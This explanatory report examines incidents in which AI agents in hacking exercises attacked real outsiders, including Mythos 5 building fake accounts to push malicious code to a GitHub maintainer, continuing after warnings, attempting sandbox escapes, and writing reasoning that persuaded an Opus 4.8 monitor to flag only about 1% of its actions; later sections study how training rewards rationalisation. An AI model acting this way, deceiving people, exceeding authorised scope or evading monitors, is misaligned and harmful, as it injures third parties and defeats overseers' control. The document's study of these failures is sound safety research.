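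When the researchers asked the research model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers, but it continued anyway in 210 of those 225. It usually either argued that this particular target was simulated or narrowed what it planned to do. In another experiment, the researchers showed it only clear evidence that the internet was real. It then left the real targets alone, but always began to search for other targets that might be simulated.

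### A way out of the task

The model had a reason to keep searching, because it could no longer complete its task and had no approved way to end it. The researchers changed the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty, using a command and a valid explanation, if a failure in the environment made the task impossible. When restarted from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, the research model took this exit within four turns in every run. When restarted from the point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns in 40% of runs.

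This finding suggests that part of the bias came from the situation. With an acceptable way to stop, the model had less need to conclude that a stranger's computer was a legitimate target. The offer worked less well later in the run, which fits the momentum effect, but the comparison is rough because the model also faced a different problem by then.

The early version of Opus 4.6 shows what can happen when an agent has no working way to quit. It had accidentally made its target unreachable, realised that the task was impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic's software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also looked for other machines and broke into one belonging to a third party.

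Its explanation differed from Mythos 5's. It never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. However, in 87% of its reasoning blocks it treated the attacks as aimed at machines belonging to the exercise, and it raised the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1%. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it always said yes. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others and considers it less serious, largely because of the attempts to stop.

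### Knowing that the target was real

After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against its assigned target, Opus 4.7 found the website of a company with a similar name and wrote that the company was real. It then assumed that the company must be part of the exercise, because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise's network. The model did this in four runs, all against the same company.

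When the researchers inserted questions during the attack, Opus 4.7 agreed 89% of the time that the company was real and said 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter. When asked to assign probabilities to three explanations, it gave 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated company. A one-in-four chance of attacking an unrelated company should have made it check. In reruns of key moments, however, doubts about ownership or permission appeared in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

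The model lost its confidence when the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's working system. It then always conceded that it had no permission. In this second, more specific question, the researchers added no facts about the company and only asked the model to name a source for something it had taken for granted.

Anthropic then tested which facts changed its behaviour:

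| Addition to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Tried something more intrusive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| Registration record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this made almost no difference, as expected, but evidence about permission made a large difference. The model was careless about whether it had permission, but its stated belief seems to have guided what it did. Its mistake was therefore easier to correct than Mythos 5's, provided that someone supplied the right fact. Nothing in the original run supplied that fact, and the model didn't look for it.

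### What the activations add

Anthropic also used two tools to look for differences between what the models wrote and their internal state. The template lens scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a body of text. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a paragraph of ordinary language that sometimes includes made-up details.

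In sentences where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, the template lens showed raised scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The sentences themselves contained no such hedging. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's description included a sign that it was real.

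These results are compatible with unspoken doubt, but they could also occur without it. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the tool outputs as real, so it would be surprising if the activations contained none of that information. As with probes, information can be present without affecting what a model does.

The autoencoder also produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic found a stable signal of this kind in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Anthropic suggests that the description may only summarise the text, since the model was in fact arguing that its environment was simulated and would probably have continued its actions afterwards.

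The signal appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in which the research model said it would spare a real target and then carried on. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. That comparison doesn't rule out the benign reading either, because those answers contained no argument for continuing for the tool to describe. The company calls the interpretability evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own. The case for biased reasoning rests mainly on the isolated evidence, the inconsistent answers and the edited transcripts.

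### Replications in a simulated internet

A few transcripts can't show how often models behave this way, so Anthropic built artificial versions of the situation. In one version, a model could solve a hacking exercise only by leaving the permitted systems for an internet that another model simulated. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In another version, the model had an ordinary programming or data task that it couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

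| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the hacking exercise. Anthropic also calls it the model most likely to try to leave the sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in Anthropic's own figures. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but somewhat worse than several older models on the hacking exercise, so results on that exercise did not improve steadily from one generation to the next. In a third scenario, based on an attack by OpenAI's agents, none of the eight models attacked a simulated version of Hugging Face, a site that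 hosts AI models.

In every run with severely harmful actions, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of its severely harmful runs, Mythos 5 dismissed the whole environment as simulated in its chain of thought. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors.

These models were right that the environment was a simulation. The messages from people in it came from a language model and sometimes read that way. A model that notices this and then attacks a fake server has hurt nobody, and its reasoning may be sound. The automated auditor that ran the tests also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages probably overstate how often models would misbehave in a fixed environment. Anthropic still objects to models treating an action as acceptable because it is simulated, since a model that can't reliably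 tell simulations from real systems will sometimes apply the same reasoning to real ones.

Models might behave better or worse when they suspect a simulation. People often worry that they behave better, but an Anthropic researcher said that Claude may respect limits better when it believes a situation is real, according to *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026). Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that in a later Anthropic test, newer models misused material outside their sandbox in at most 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5, but the newer models also suspected a test more often.

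The original transcripts avoid part of this problem because they contain real outputs from the internet. Anthropic had nine models continue three of these transcripts from their decisive moments. From the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. But Opus 5 almost always went ahead in the research model's transcript.

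Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 were each less likely than the other models to hold back in their own transcripts. This may be because models give more weight to text they wrote themselves. But the researchers also chose these moments because that model had gone wrong there, so it was likely to look worse than the others in repeats of the step.

### Reasoning that persuaded a monitor

Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a prompted copy of Opus 4.8 followed by a second filter, on the incident transcripts. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the chain of thought led it to classify the activity as simulated and therefore allowed. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

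Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the research model's case, the actions alone raised no alarm, and the monitor caught the incident only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it. A monitor could read the transcript both with and without the reasoning and raise an alarm if either version looks bad, though this would cause more false alarms. Anthropic also reports that its newer monitors, built to block sandbox escape attempts in real time, reliably catch this behaviour.

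### How far to trust the assessment

Many of the figures describe a single run. Anthropic sampled Mythos 5 thousands of times, but always from variations on one transcript, so the results give little evidence of how often such runs occur. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. That search relied on signs of internet access and on Claude's review of 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and it didn't cover tests that outside organisations had run themselves, such as those in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An earlier search had missed the Opus 4.6 incident.

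Language models graded most of the outputs, and the researchers couldn't check them all by hand. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than single percentages, because a grader that is too strict will be too strict in both conditions. This reasoning supports the comparisons in the experiments with reminders and added evidence. It applies less well to the contrast between 79% and 1%, because fresh copies of the model labelled the evidence in one condition, while the researchers classified the original model's reasoning in the other.

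The edited transcripts are also limited because they began partway through a run, after the model had already done questionable things, and because another Claude model invented the tool responses in the longer continuations. Some of the bad behaviour may simply continue what was already there. This is a fair way to study whether a model persists in what it has started, but it can't show what the model would have done if it had seen the same evidence at the start.

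Anthropic was also assessing its own models. It chose the tests, wrote the graders and decided how to describe the results, including its judgement that the incidents are not a new kind of misalignment. However, the September assessment is considerably more critical of the models than the July report was, and it acknowledges that the company's testing before release gave no warning. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check its interpretation.

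METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is conducting its own investigation of all four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out a separate, much lighter review for METR, based only on that internal report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is also separate from the investigation.

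## Agents that went on after being warned

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests new models, had an incident similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic's tests were meant to have no internet access, but AISI allowed access on purpose. AISI wanted to measure the most that the models could do, so it also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The task was again a capture-the-flag exercise, with the protected data on a simulated network, and AISI ran it 122 times with seven models.

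UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

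In the most serious case, Mythos 5 failed to reach the data by the intended methods. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), it noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and wrongly assumed that a stranger's project there was part of the exercise. It proposed a change to the project that contained harmful code. When the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected it, the model created false identities and used them to vouch for the code. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when time ran out. AISI found that no harm had resulted.

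Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes the model telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." The model had also edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public. These responses alone don't show that it would have ignored a warning from a source it trusted. If it thought the maintainer was a scripted character, it could have treated the warning as another obstacle in the exercise.

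The set-up explains some of the behaviour. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But in other runs an agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI also hadn't told its agents to stay off the internet, so Mythos 5 had less reason to assume that GitHub was fake than in Anthropic's test.

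In August, UK AISI could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. AISI and Anthropic each published a follow-up analysis on 23 October. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but the two groups shared and discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

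### What Mythos 5 answered and what it did

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's follow-up, made use of compaction. They had the software condense the run into a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the harmful code. The original summary called the people involved "personas". A guess from the model's earlier reasoning had become a plain description in its notes, with nothing to mark it as a guess. The researchers replaced such words with neutral ones in every test, then added up to 16 clarifications. Among other things, these stated that:

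- the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise;
- the model had found it through a coincidence of keywords;
- the people it was targeting were outside the authorised scope;
- the attack would affect real people;
- nothing in the exercise used the maintainer's software, so the attack couldn't lead to the protected data.

Using the edited summary, the researchers then either let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns or asked it directly whether the attack was in scope and would harm a real person. When the model continued, a simulator invented the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. To measure behaviour, the researchers ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

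With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Its behaviour didn't change. It continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications in the summary. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every such run included an attempt.)

The researchers next added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and any rate in that range is too high for an action that was explicitly prohibited. But the order stopped the model in 22 runs, whereas the 16 clarifications had not stopped it in any, so Mythos 5 responded far more to an instruction than to the facts that made the instruction necessary.

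The summary itself may partly explain why the model's answers differed from its actions. Its list of next steps still included further moves against the maintainer, so a model that resumed the task had both the clarifications and a plan to carry on. The model could draw on the clarifications when asked directly about harm, yet follow the plan when working on the task. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that limits on scope would usually come from the user's prompt or the system prompt, which a developer writes to govern the whole run, rather than from a summary.

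The size of the gap also depended on which question the researchers asked. All seven models in the main comparison consistently answered that the attack would cause harm, and six of them often continued it anyway. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only for Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. A question that mentions harm may prompt a model to agree that there is some.

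In many runs, the models' reasoning didn't mention harm at all, so there was no argument for a reader to find fault with. Depending on the model, the reasoning explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model continued the attack. A model can evidently give the right answer about harm when asked and still never raise the subject while working.

### Errors in one direction

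Where Mythos 5 did argue that the maintainer was simulated, its arguments were often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification from the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and counted how often each appeared. The most common, with a frequency of 90%, was that an AI agent maintained the project because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. But many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude as an assistant.

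Some justifications were circular. Mythos 5 argued that responsible designers would never send an agent against a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the designers had sent it to the project, but it had found the project by itself. It also took dates in 2026 as a sign of a fictional future, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. In a few answers, it treated agreement between independent sources as a sign of a thorough simulation, though such agreement is, if anything, evidence that the sources are real.

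Every invalid justification the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is what one would expect if the model favoured the answer that allowed it to continue. But the maintainer was real, so any argument that the maintainer was simulated had to contain a mistake, while a bad argument for the true answer is easy to overlook. A better test would include a matching case in which the maintainer was simulated. A model that was merely careless should sometimes call that maintainer real for bad reasons.

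The change in Mythos 5's stated belief over time is harder to explain as carelessness, because it went in a predictable direction while most of the evidence pointed the other way. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, it more often answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task, and it gave more invalid justifications. The researchers also had Opus 5 judge whether the results of Mythos 5's actions linked the maintainer to the exercise. Opus 5 found evidence against a link in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six and evidence for a link in one.

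The environment in these runs was simulated, so the model could have been noticing real signs of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues think this unlikely, because its reasoning raised the possibility of simulated results in only 9% of runs. The same doubt affects another of their tests, which told models to investigate whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models mostly concluded that the maintainer was real. Because the results they saw were invented, it isn't clear what a sound investigator should have concluded.

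The original transcript contains a similar inconsistency. Infobae reports that Mythos 5 treated the project's maintainers as part of the simulation but described other users in the same conversation as real people. In one of AISI's replications, the model similarly reasoned that a public discussion was "presumably staged" although it considered one of the participants real. It is hard to see what evidence could have supported both views, but together they allowed the model to proceed against the people it needed to deceive.

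### When the warning came

Anthropic again replayed the original transcript from chosen points. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 went on to attack in 83% of replays from one point before the attack, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Infobae reports two further experiments. In one, the researchers edited the model's notes before the attack to warn that its actions could harm real people, and the attack rate fell from 83% to 13%. In the other, they replayed the run with the attack already under way. Mythos 5 then stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when they inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

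Expressed as the share of replays in which the model held back, the results are:

| Point in the run | No warning or evidence added | Warning or evidence added |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 17% | 87% |
| During the attack | 2% | 5% |

The two rows measure slightly different things. The early edit was a warning about harm and the late one was evidence about the developers, and declining to start is different from stopping. The replays of the attack also began from a transcript in which the model had already passed up its chances to stop. Even so, these details can't easily explain why the difference is 70 points in one row and only 3 in the other.

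AISI's results fit this pattern. Like Anthropic's early warning, the 16 clarifications were edits to the model's notes, and they made the same points, including about the harm to real people. But they appeared in a summary of an attack that had already started, in which the model had approached the project under a false identity, and they had no effect on its behaviour.

A warning is easier to heed before an attack, when the model has little more than an idea to give up. Later, its context is full of steps that make sense only if the target is legitimate. Anthropic calls this effect momentum, a term it also used in its September assessment. According to Infobae's account of Anthropic's explanation, the model's own progress notes convinced it that its approach had already been validated. Compacting the context into a summary could make this worse, because the summary may keep the plan and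 drop the doubts about it.

Late warnings can still work if they are orders. AISI's prohibition came as late as its clarifications did, but it stopped the attack in most runs. For someone who supervises an agent, this suggests stating the limits before work begins, repeating them in every summary, and telling the agent to stop instead of relying on it to infer this from the facts. Even when models in AISI's replications abandoned the attack, they typically didn't undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

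### Other developers' models

The replications all started from one transcript, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 different scenarios to see whether the behaviour occurred more widely. Each scenario gave a model a simulated security challenge with a specified target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers measured how often the model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise. The table shows these rates and the main reason the models wrote down for not trying.

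| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
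| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons for the low rates make them less reassuring. GPT-5.5 never delivered harmful code, but mostly because it identified practical difficulties, so it might deliver such code if the attack were easier. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because it ran out of context in 153 of 200 runs.

As in Anthropic's tests, this comparison is harder to interpret when a model suspects it is in a simulation. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison of answers and actions. Its attacks still went beyond the scope it had been given, but they are weak evidence of what it would do to a real person.

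The newer Claude models may have attacked less because they suspected that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. Opus 5.5 was the only model in the main comparison that never continued the attack in the replications, and it also showed more awareness of a possible test in its reasoning. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing explains the newer models' improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit better training. Rerunning the scenarios without the signs of a test would help settle this, but the researchers are still working to make their simulations realistic enough.

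They nevertheless advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model said it was in a simulation. They cite OpenAI's finding that its models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic from real use. If models sometimes say this when it is false, the statement can't show that an action would have been harmless.

All of AISI's tests were security challenges, in which the agent's task is to break into computers. They don't show whether an agent that books travel or edits documents would also go on after a warning.

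### Motive, judgement or persistence

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, most likely aimed at completing its task. It may instead have been bad at judging its situation. Mistaking the current year for a fictional one looks like an ordinary error, and Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, though less often. The researchers reply that Mythos 5 is more capable than other Claude models that made fewer errors. That is a reasonable point, but a more capable model can still be worse at judging its situation. A stronger objection to this explanation is that Mythos 5 went on attacking in conditions where it usually judged the harm correctly, and a mistake about who the maintainer was can't explain those runs.

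Plain persistence fits them better. On this reading, the model carries out the plan in its notes and gives little thought to the people affected, which would explain the many runs in which harm never came up. Mythos 5 also continued when its notes recorded that the attack couldn't reach the protected data, so the plan no longer served its task. People do something similar when they put more effort into a failing project because they have already started it.

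But persistence alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5 became more certain that the maintainer was simulated while the evidence pointed the other way. It also doesn't explain the effect of Anthropic's early warning. A note about harm to strangers cut the attack rate from 83% to 13%, so such harm must have made some difference to the model.

The explanations may apply to different parts of the behaviour. Motivated reasoning best explains how the model's answers changed, and persistence is the simplest explanation for why it kept going. It is unclear how much the biased answers contributed to the attack, since the model continued it even when its answers were right. Researchers could test for a motive by giving the model an easy, permitted way to finish its task before asking about the maintainer. If its answers became more accurate although the evidence hadn't changed, the need to finish was probably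 biasing them. If they stayed the same, poor judgement would be more likely.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that reached whatever conclusion helped complete the task, regardless of the evidence. They call their own evidence indirect because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

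## What training does to rationalisation

Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that Mythos 5's training had favoured any reasoning that led to a completed task. A reward for outcomes could do this, because it changes the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer. In the simplest case, an attempt earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let x be the question, r the model's reasoning, ŷ its answer and y the right answer. Each attempt then moves the model in the direction

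1[ŷ = y] × ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x)

The first factor is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The second is the adjustment that makes this reasoning and this answer more probable. A right answer therefore reinforces every step written before it, including steps that were false or had no effect.

Rewarding sound and unsound reasoning equally doesn't by itself favour bad arguments. Suppose that in 100 attempts at a problem, a model finds 30 sound derivations and reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning ten times. The reward strengthens both habits. On a harder problem, the model may find no sound derivation but still reach the right answer ten times through unsound reasoning, so the reward strengthens only the unsound reasoning. An outcome reward is most likely to teach rationalisation where the model can't find the right answer by sound reasoning but can reach it by unsound reasoning.

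### Right answers without a derivation

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, rewarding it for right answers, and then read its solutions. One problem asked for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. After two simple pairs failed, the model wrote down the correct pair with no derivation, checked it for n = 1, and wrote that it was the only solution. The researchers call this kind of jump a miracle step. They also found five other kinds of unsound solution that reached the right answer, such as those that divide by a quantity that might be zero.

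Chance can't easily explain the jumps, because the answers in one of the contests Mang and colleagues used can be any whole number from 0 to 999. They also had the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right one for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other unsound solutions. The model may have memorised many of the answers in pretraining, though the researchers acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational.

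Some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning even before a model is trained with outcome rewards, and those rewards fail to remove them. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) sampled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of its starting models for training, and Claude judged 26% of the right answers to have flawed reasoning.

The alternative is a process reward, which scores the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that these rewards give more detailed feedback but are harder to collect, and easier for a model to exploit if the developer specifies them badly. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem and trained a second model to score whole solutions against it from 0 to 10. They repeated the original training with this score as the reward. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and cases of ignored preconditions from 232 to 113. Harmless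 slips rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to the longer derivations.

The two runs used the same starting model and the same problems, so the difference in reward probably caused the change. As with the calibration reward that Damani and colleagues used, the improvement came from scoring something that a reward for correctness does not measure. However, Gemini both wrote the marking schemes and judged the final solutions, though its judgements agreed well with human ones. The study also covers only mathematics, where a marking scheme is comparatively easy to write.

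### Arguing for a known answer

Some training methods involve prompting a model to justify an answer it has been given. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answer questions with written reasoning. They kept the attempts that reached the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process. The model can't learn this way from questions it always gets wrong, so for those the researchers supplied the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then deleted the hint and trained the model on the reasoning as if it had been produced without help. They call this step "rationalization".

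In each of these training examples, a hint determined the answer and the text doesn't mention it. In a hint experiment, that would count as a failure to disclose, but here nobody uses the text to find out how the model reached its answer. The trained model will be given new questions with no hint, so the reasoning is useful if its steps would lead to the answer without one.

Working backwards is a good way to find such steps. A student who knows that a right triangle has a perimeter of 30 and two sides of 5 and 12 can see that the third side must be 13. That may remind her of Pythagoras' theorem, which she can use on the next triangle without knowing the answer. A model given only the question x draws its reasoning r from p(r | x), while a model also given the answer y as a hint draws it from p(r | x, y), where good arguments may be more common.

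The method raised GPT-J's accuracy at adding two-digit numbers from under 1% to 32% after one round of training. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the model's final accuracy was 72.5% with the hinted examples and 68.8% without them, compared with 60.0% after training on answers alone. On school mathematics the hinted examples made little difference (10.7% with them, 10.1% without).

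Whether the method teaches sound reasoning or rationalisation depends on how reliably a right answer indicates a sound argument. When a model adds numbers, a mistake in one column nearly always makes the total wrong, so keeping only the examples with right answers removes most of the faulty reasoning. Guessing succeeds more often on CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options. Suppose a model has a sound argument for 50 of 100 questions and guesses the rest. It will guess about ten correctly, so about one in six of the examples it then learns from will have a worthless argument. With two options per question, the share would be about one in three.

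A hint weakens this check further, because the model can copy the answer whatever it has argued. Zelikman and colleagues give an example from a version of the training in which some hints stayed in the text. The question was where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the listed answer was a train station. The model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, and that the answer was therefore the train station. It had apparently learned that the hinted answer was always right and that the argument didn't have to support it.

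Fudging is easier to see when the required answer is wrong. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic examples of schoolchildren's mistakes to test automated tutors. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a problem and a child's wrong answer, and asked for the working of a confident seventh-grader who had made one plausible mistake. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, gets five more from her husband, uses three and has 12 left. The package held ten, but the child had answered four. The model set up the right equation and got ten. It then wrote that because Julia had used three of her original spoons, the package size was 10 − 6 = 4.

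Ikram and colleagues call this "correct-then-fudge". A language model acting as judge gave the lowest score for realism to 23.8% of 26,584 generated solutions. That score covers fudged endings, arithmetic forced to fit and other broken solutions, so the share of fudges is unknown. The instructions had allowed the generating model to report that no plausible mistake led to the child's answer. Plausible solutions often failed a second test, in which another model read the working with the answer hidden and continued it. The judge gave 67.3% of solutions its top score, but only 42.9% led the second model to the child's answer. The second model caused some of those failures, since it recovered the answer from only about 70% of the comparison examples.

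The model was following instructions to defend a wrong answer, so this example doesn't show how often models fudge their reasoning unprompted. But if the model had been told to reach the correct answer, ten, and its equation had given four, a similar unexplained step would have produced the right result, and a filter that checks only answers would have kept the example for training.

The intuitive remedy, telling a model to disregard the answer, may not work. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studied reasoning that a model writes for an answer it has already been shown, and found that trying to suppress the answer's influence made the reasoning depend on it more. The paper compares this to the "ironic process" by which people who try not to think of something think of it more.

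### Rewarding what the instructions forbid

In these mathematical studies, the reward and the instructions at least agree on the goal. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied what happens to a model's reasoning when the reward and instructions conflict. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model, in five settings. One rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, it advised people on choices, and each setting rewarded a different recommendation: the safe option, the risky option, the immediate payoff, or the larger but delayed one.

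The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. It produced 16 responses to every request, and training made responses like the highest-scoring one more likely and those like the lowest-scoring one less likely. After ten passes through fewer than 240 requests, the model usually earned the maximum reward.

Howe and Carroll then gave the model new requests along with a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite behaviour. For example, a model trained to recommend immediate payoffs was told to follow principles that favoured long-term benefit. The constitution wasn't present during training, so the model had never been rewarded for arguing against its principles. The experiment tests whether a model that has learned a behaviour will produce such arguments when the behaviour conflicts with the constitution.

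The researchers use "motivated reasoning" much as psychologists do, to mean working towards a wanted outcome by stressing the points in its favour and playing down those against it. They separate this from unfaithfulness, because a chain of thought could accurately record a biased process. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the constitution, the request and the reasoning, and had it score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). They told it to look for signs such as logical jumps and vague statements.

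As training went on, the models followed the constitution less in every setting, and Gemini's scores for motivated reasoning rose. (Howe and Carroll graph the rise but don't give figures.) In one case, under the constitution the model should have recommended the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but it recommended taking a reward immediately. It misread a principle about being helpful as support for this choice. It then set aside a principle about creating value, on the grounds that the larger reward might not be needed in a year. Gemini accepted this reasoning and gave it a motivated-reasoning score of 1.

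Gemini's scores were otherwise close to a human reader's. One of the researchers scored 50 examples from a single setting, matching Gemini's score on 27 and coming within one point on 46. But the scores rose almost exactly as obedience fell, so Gemini may have rated reasoning as more rationalised partly because it ended in a forbidden answer. One way to check would be to have Gemini score reasoning in which the model admits the conflict and openly disobeys, which is a fault but not rationalisation.

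The prompts also made justification more likely. In the four advice settings, they told the model to state which answer it thought correct before working through the principles. When Howe and Carroll instead told the model simply to follow the constitution, it obeyed more often. In most settings, though, obedience still fell and motivated reasoning still rose over training, less smoothly than with the original prompts.

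The researchers also tested the reasoning on a monitor, an untrained copy of the same Llama model that judged whether each response followed the constitution. They counted the violations that the monitor caught when given only the answer but missed when also given the reasoning. This count rose over training in all five settings. With Gemini as the monitor, it was never more than two out of about 60 responses at any stage of training. A large monitor isn't always enough, though, as the reasoning of Mythos 5 later misled a much stronger one, a copy of Opus 4.8.

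Howe and Carroll tested one model of 8 billion parameters and ran each experiment once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. Every training example rewarded the unwanted behaviour, which no developer would do on purpose. The researchers ask whether training with 5% bad examples would have a proportionate effect or none. The tasks were also easy enough to answer without reasoning. A model that has to reason to find its answer may be less able to distort its argument.

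### Looking for the cause in real training

After the security incidents, Anthropic looked for where biased reasoning originated in its own models' training. To compare the models, its researchers first built 12 simulated scenarios that had drawn biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other models, such as a hacking exercise that tempted the model to attack computers outside the permitted network. They ran each scenario five times per model, and another model graded the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The argument that publishing a package to a registry isn't really attacking the registry, for example, counted as severely biased.

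| Model | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Seven earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 | 5 to 7 | 4.5 to 5.9 |
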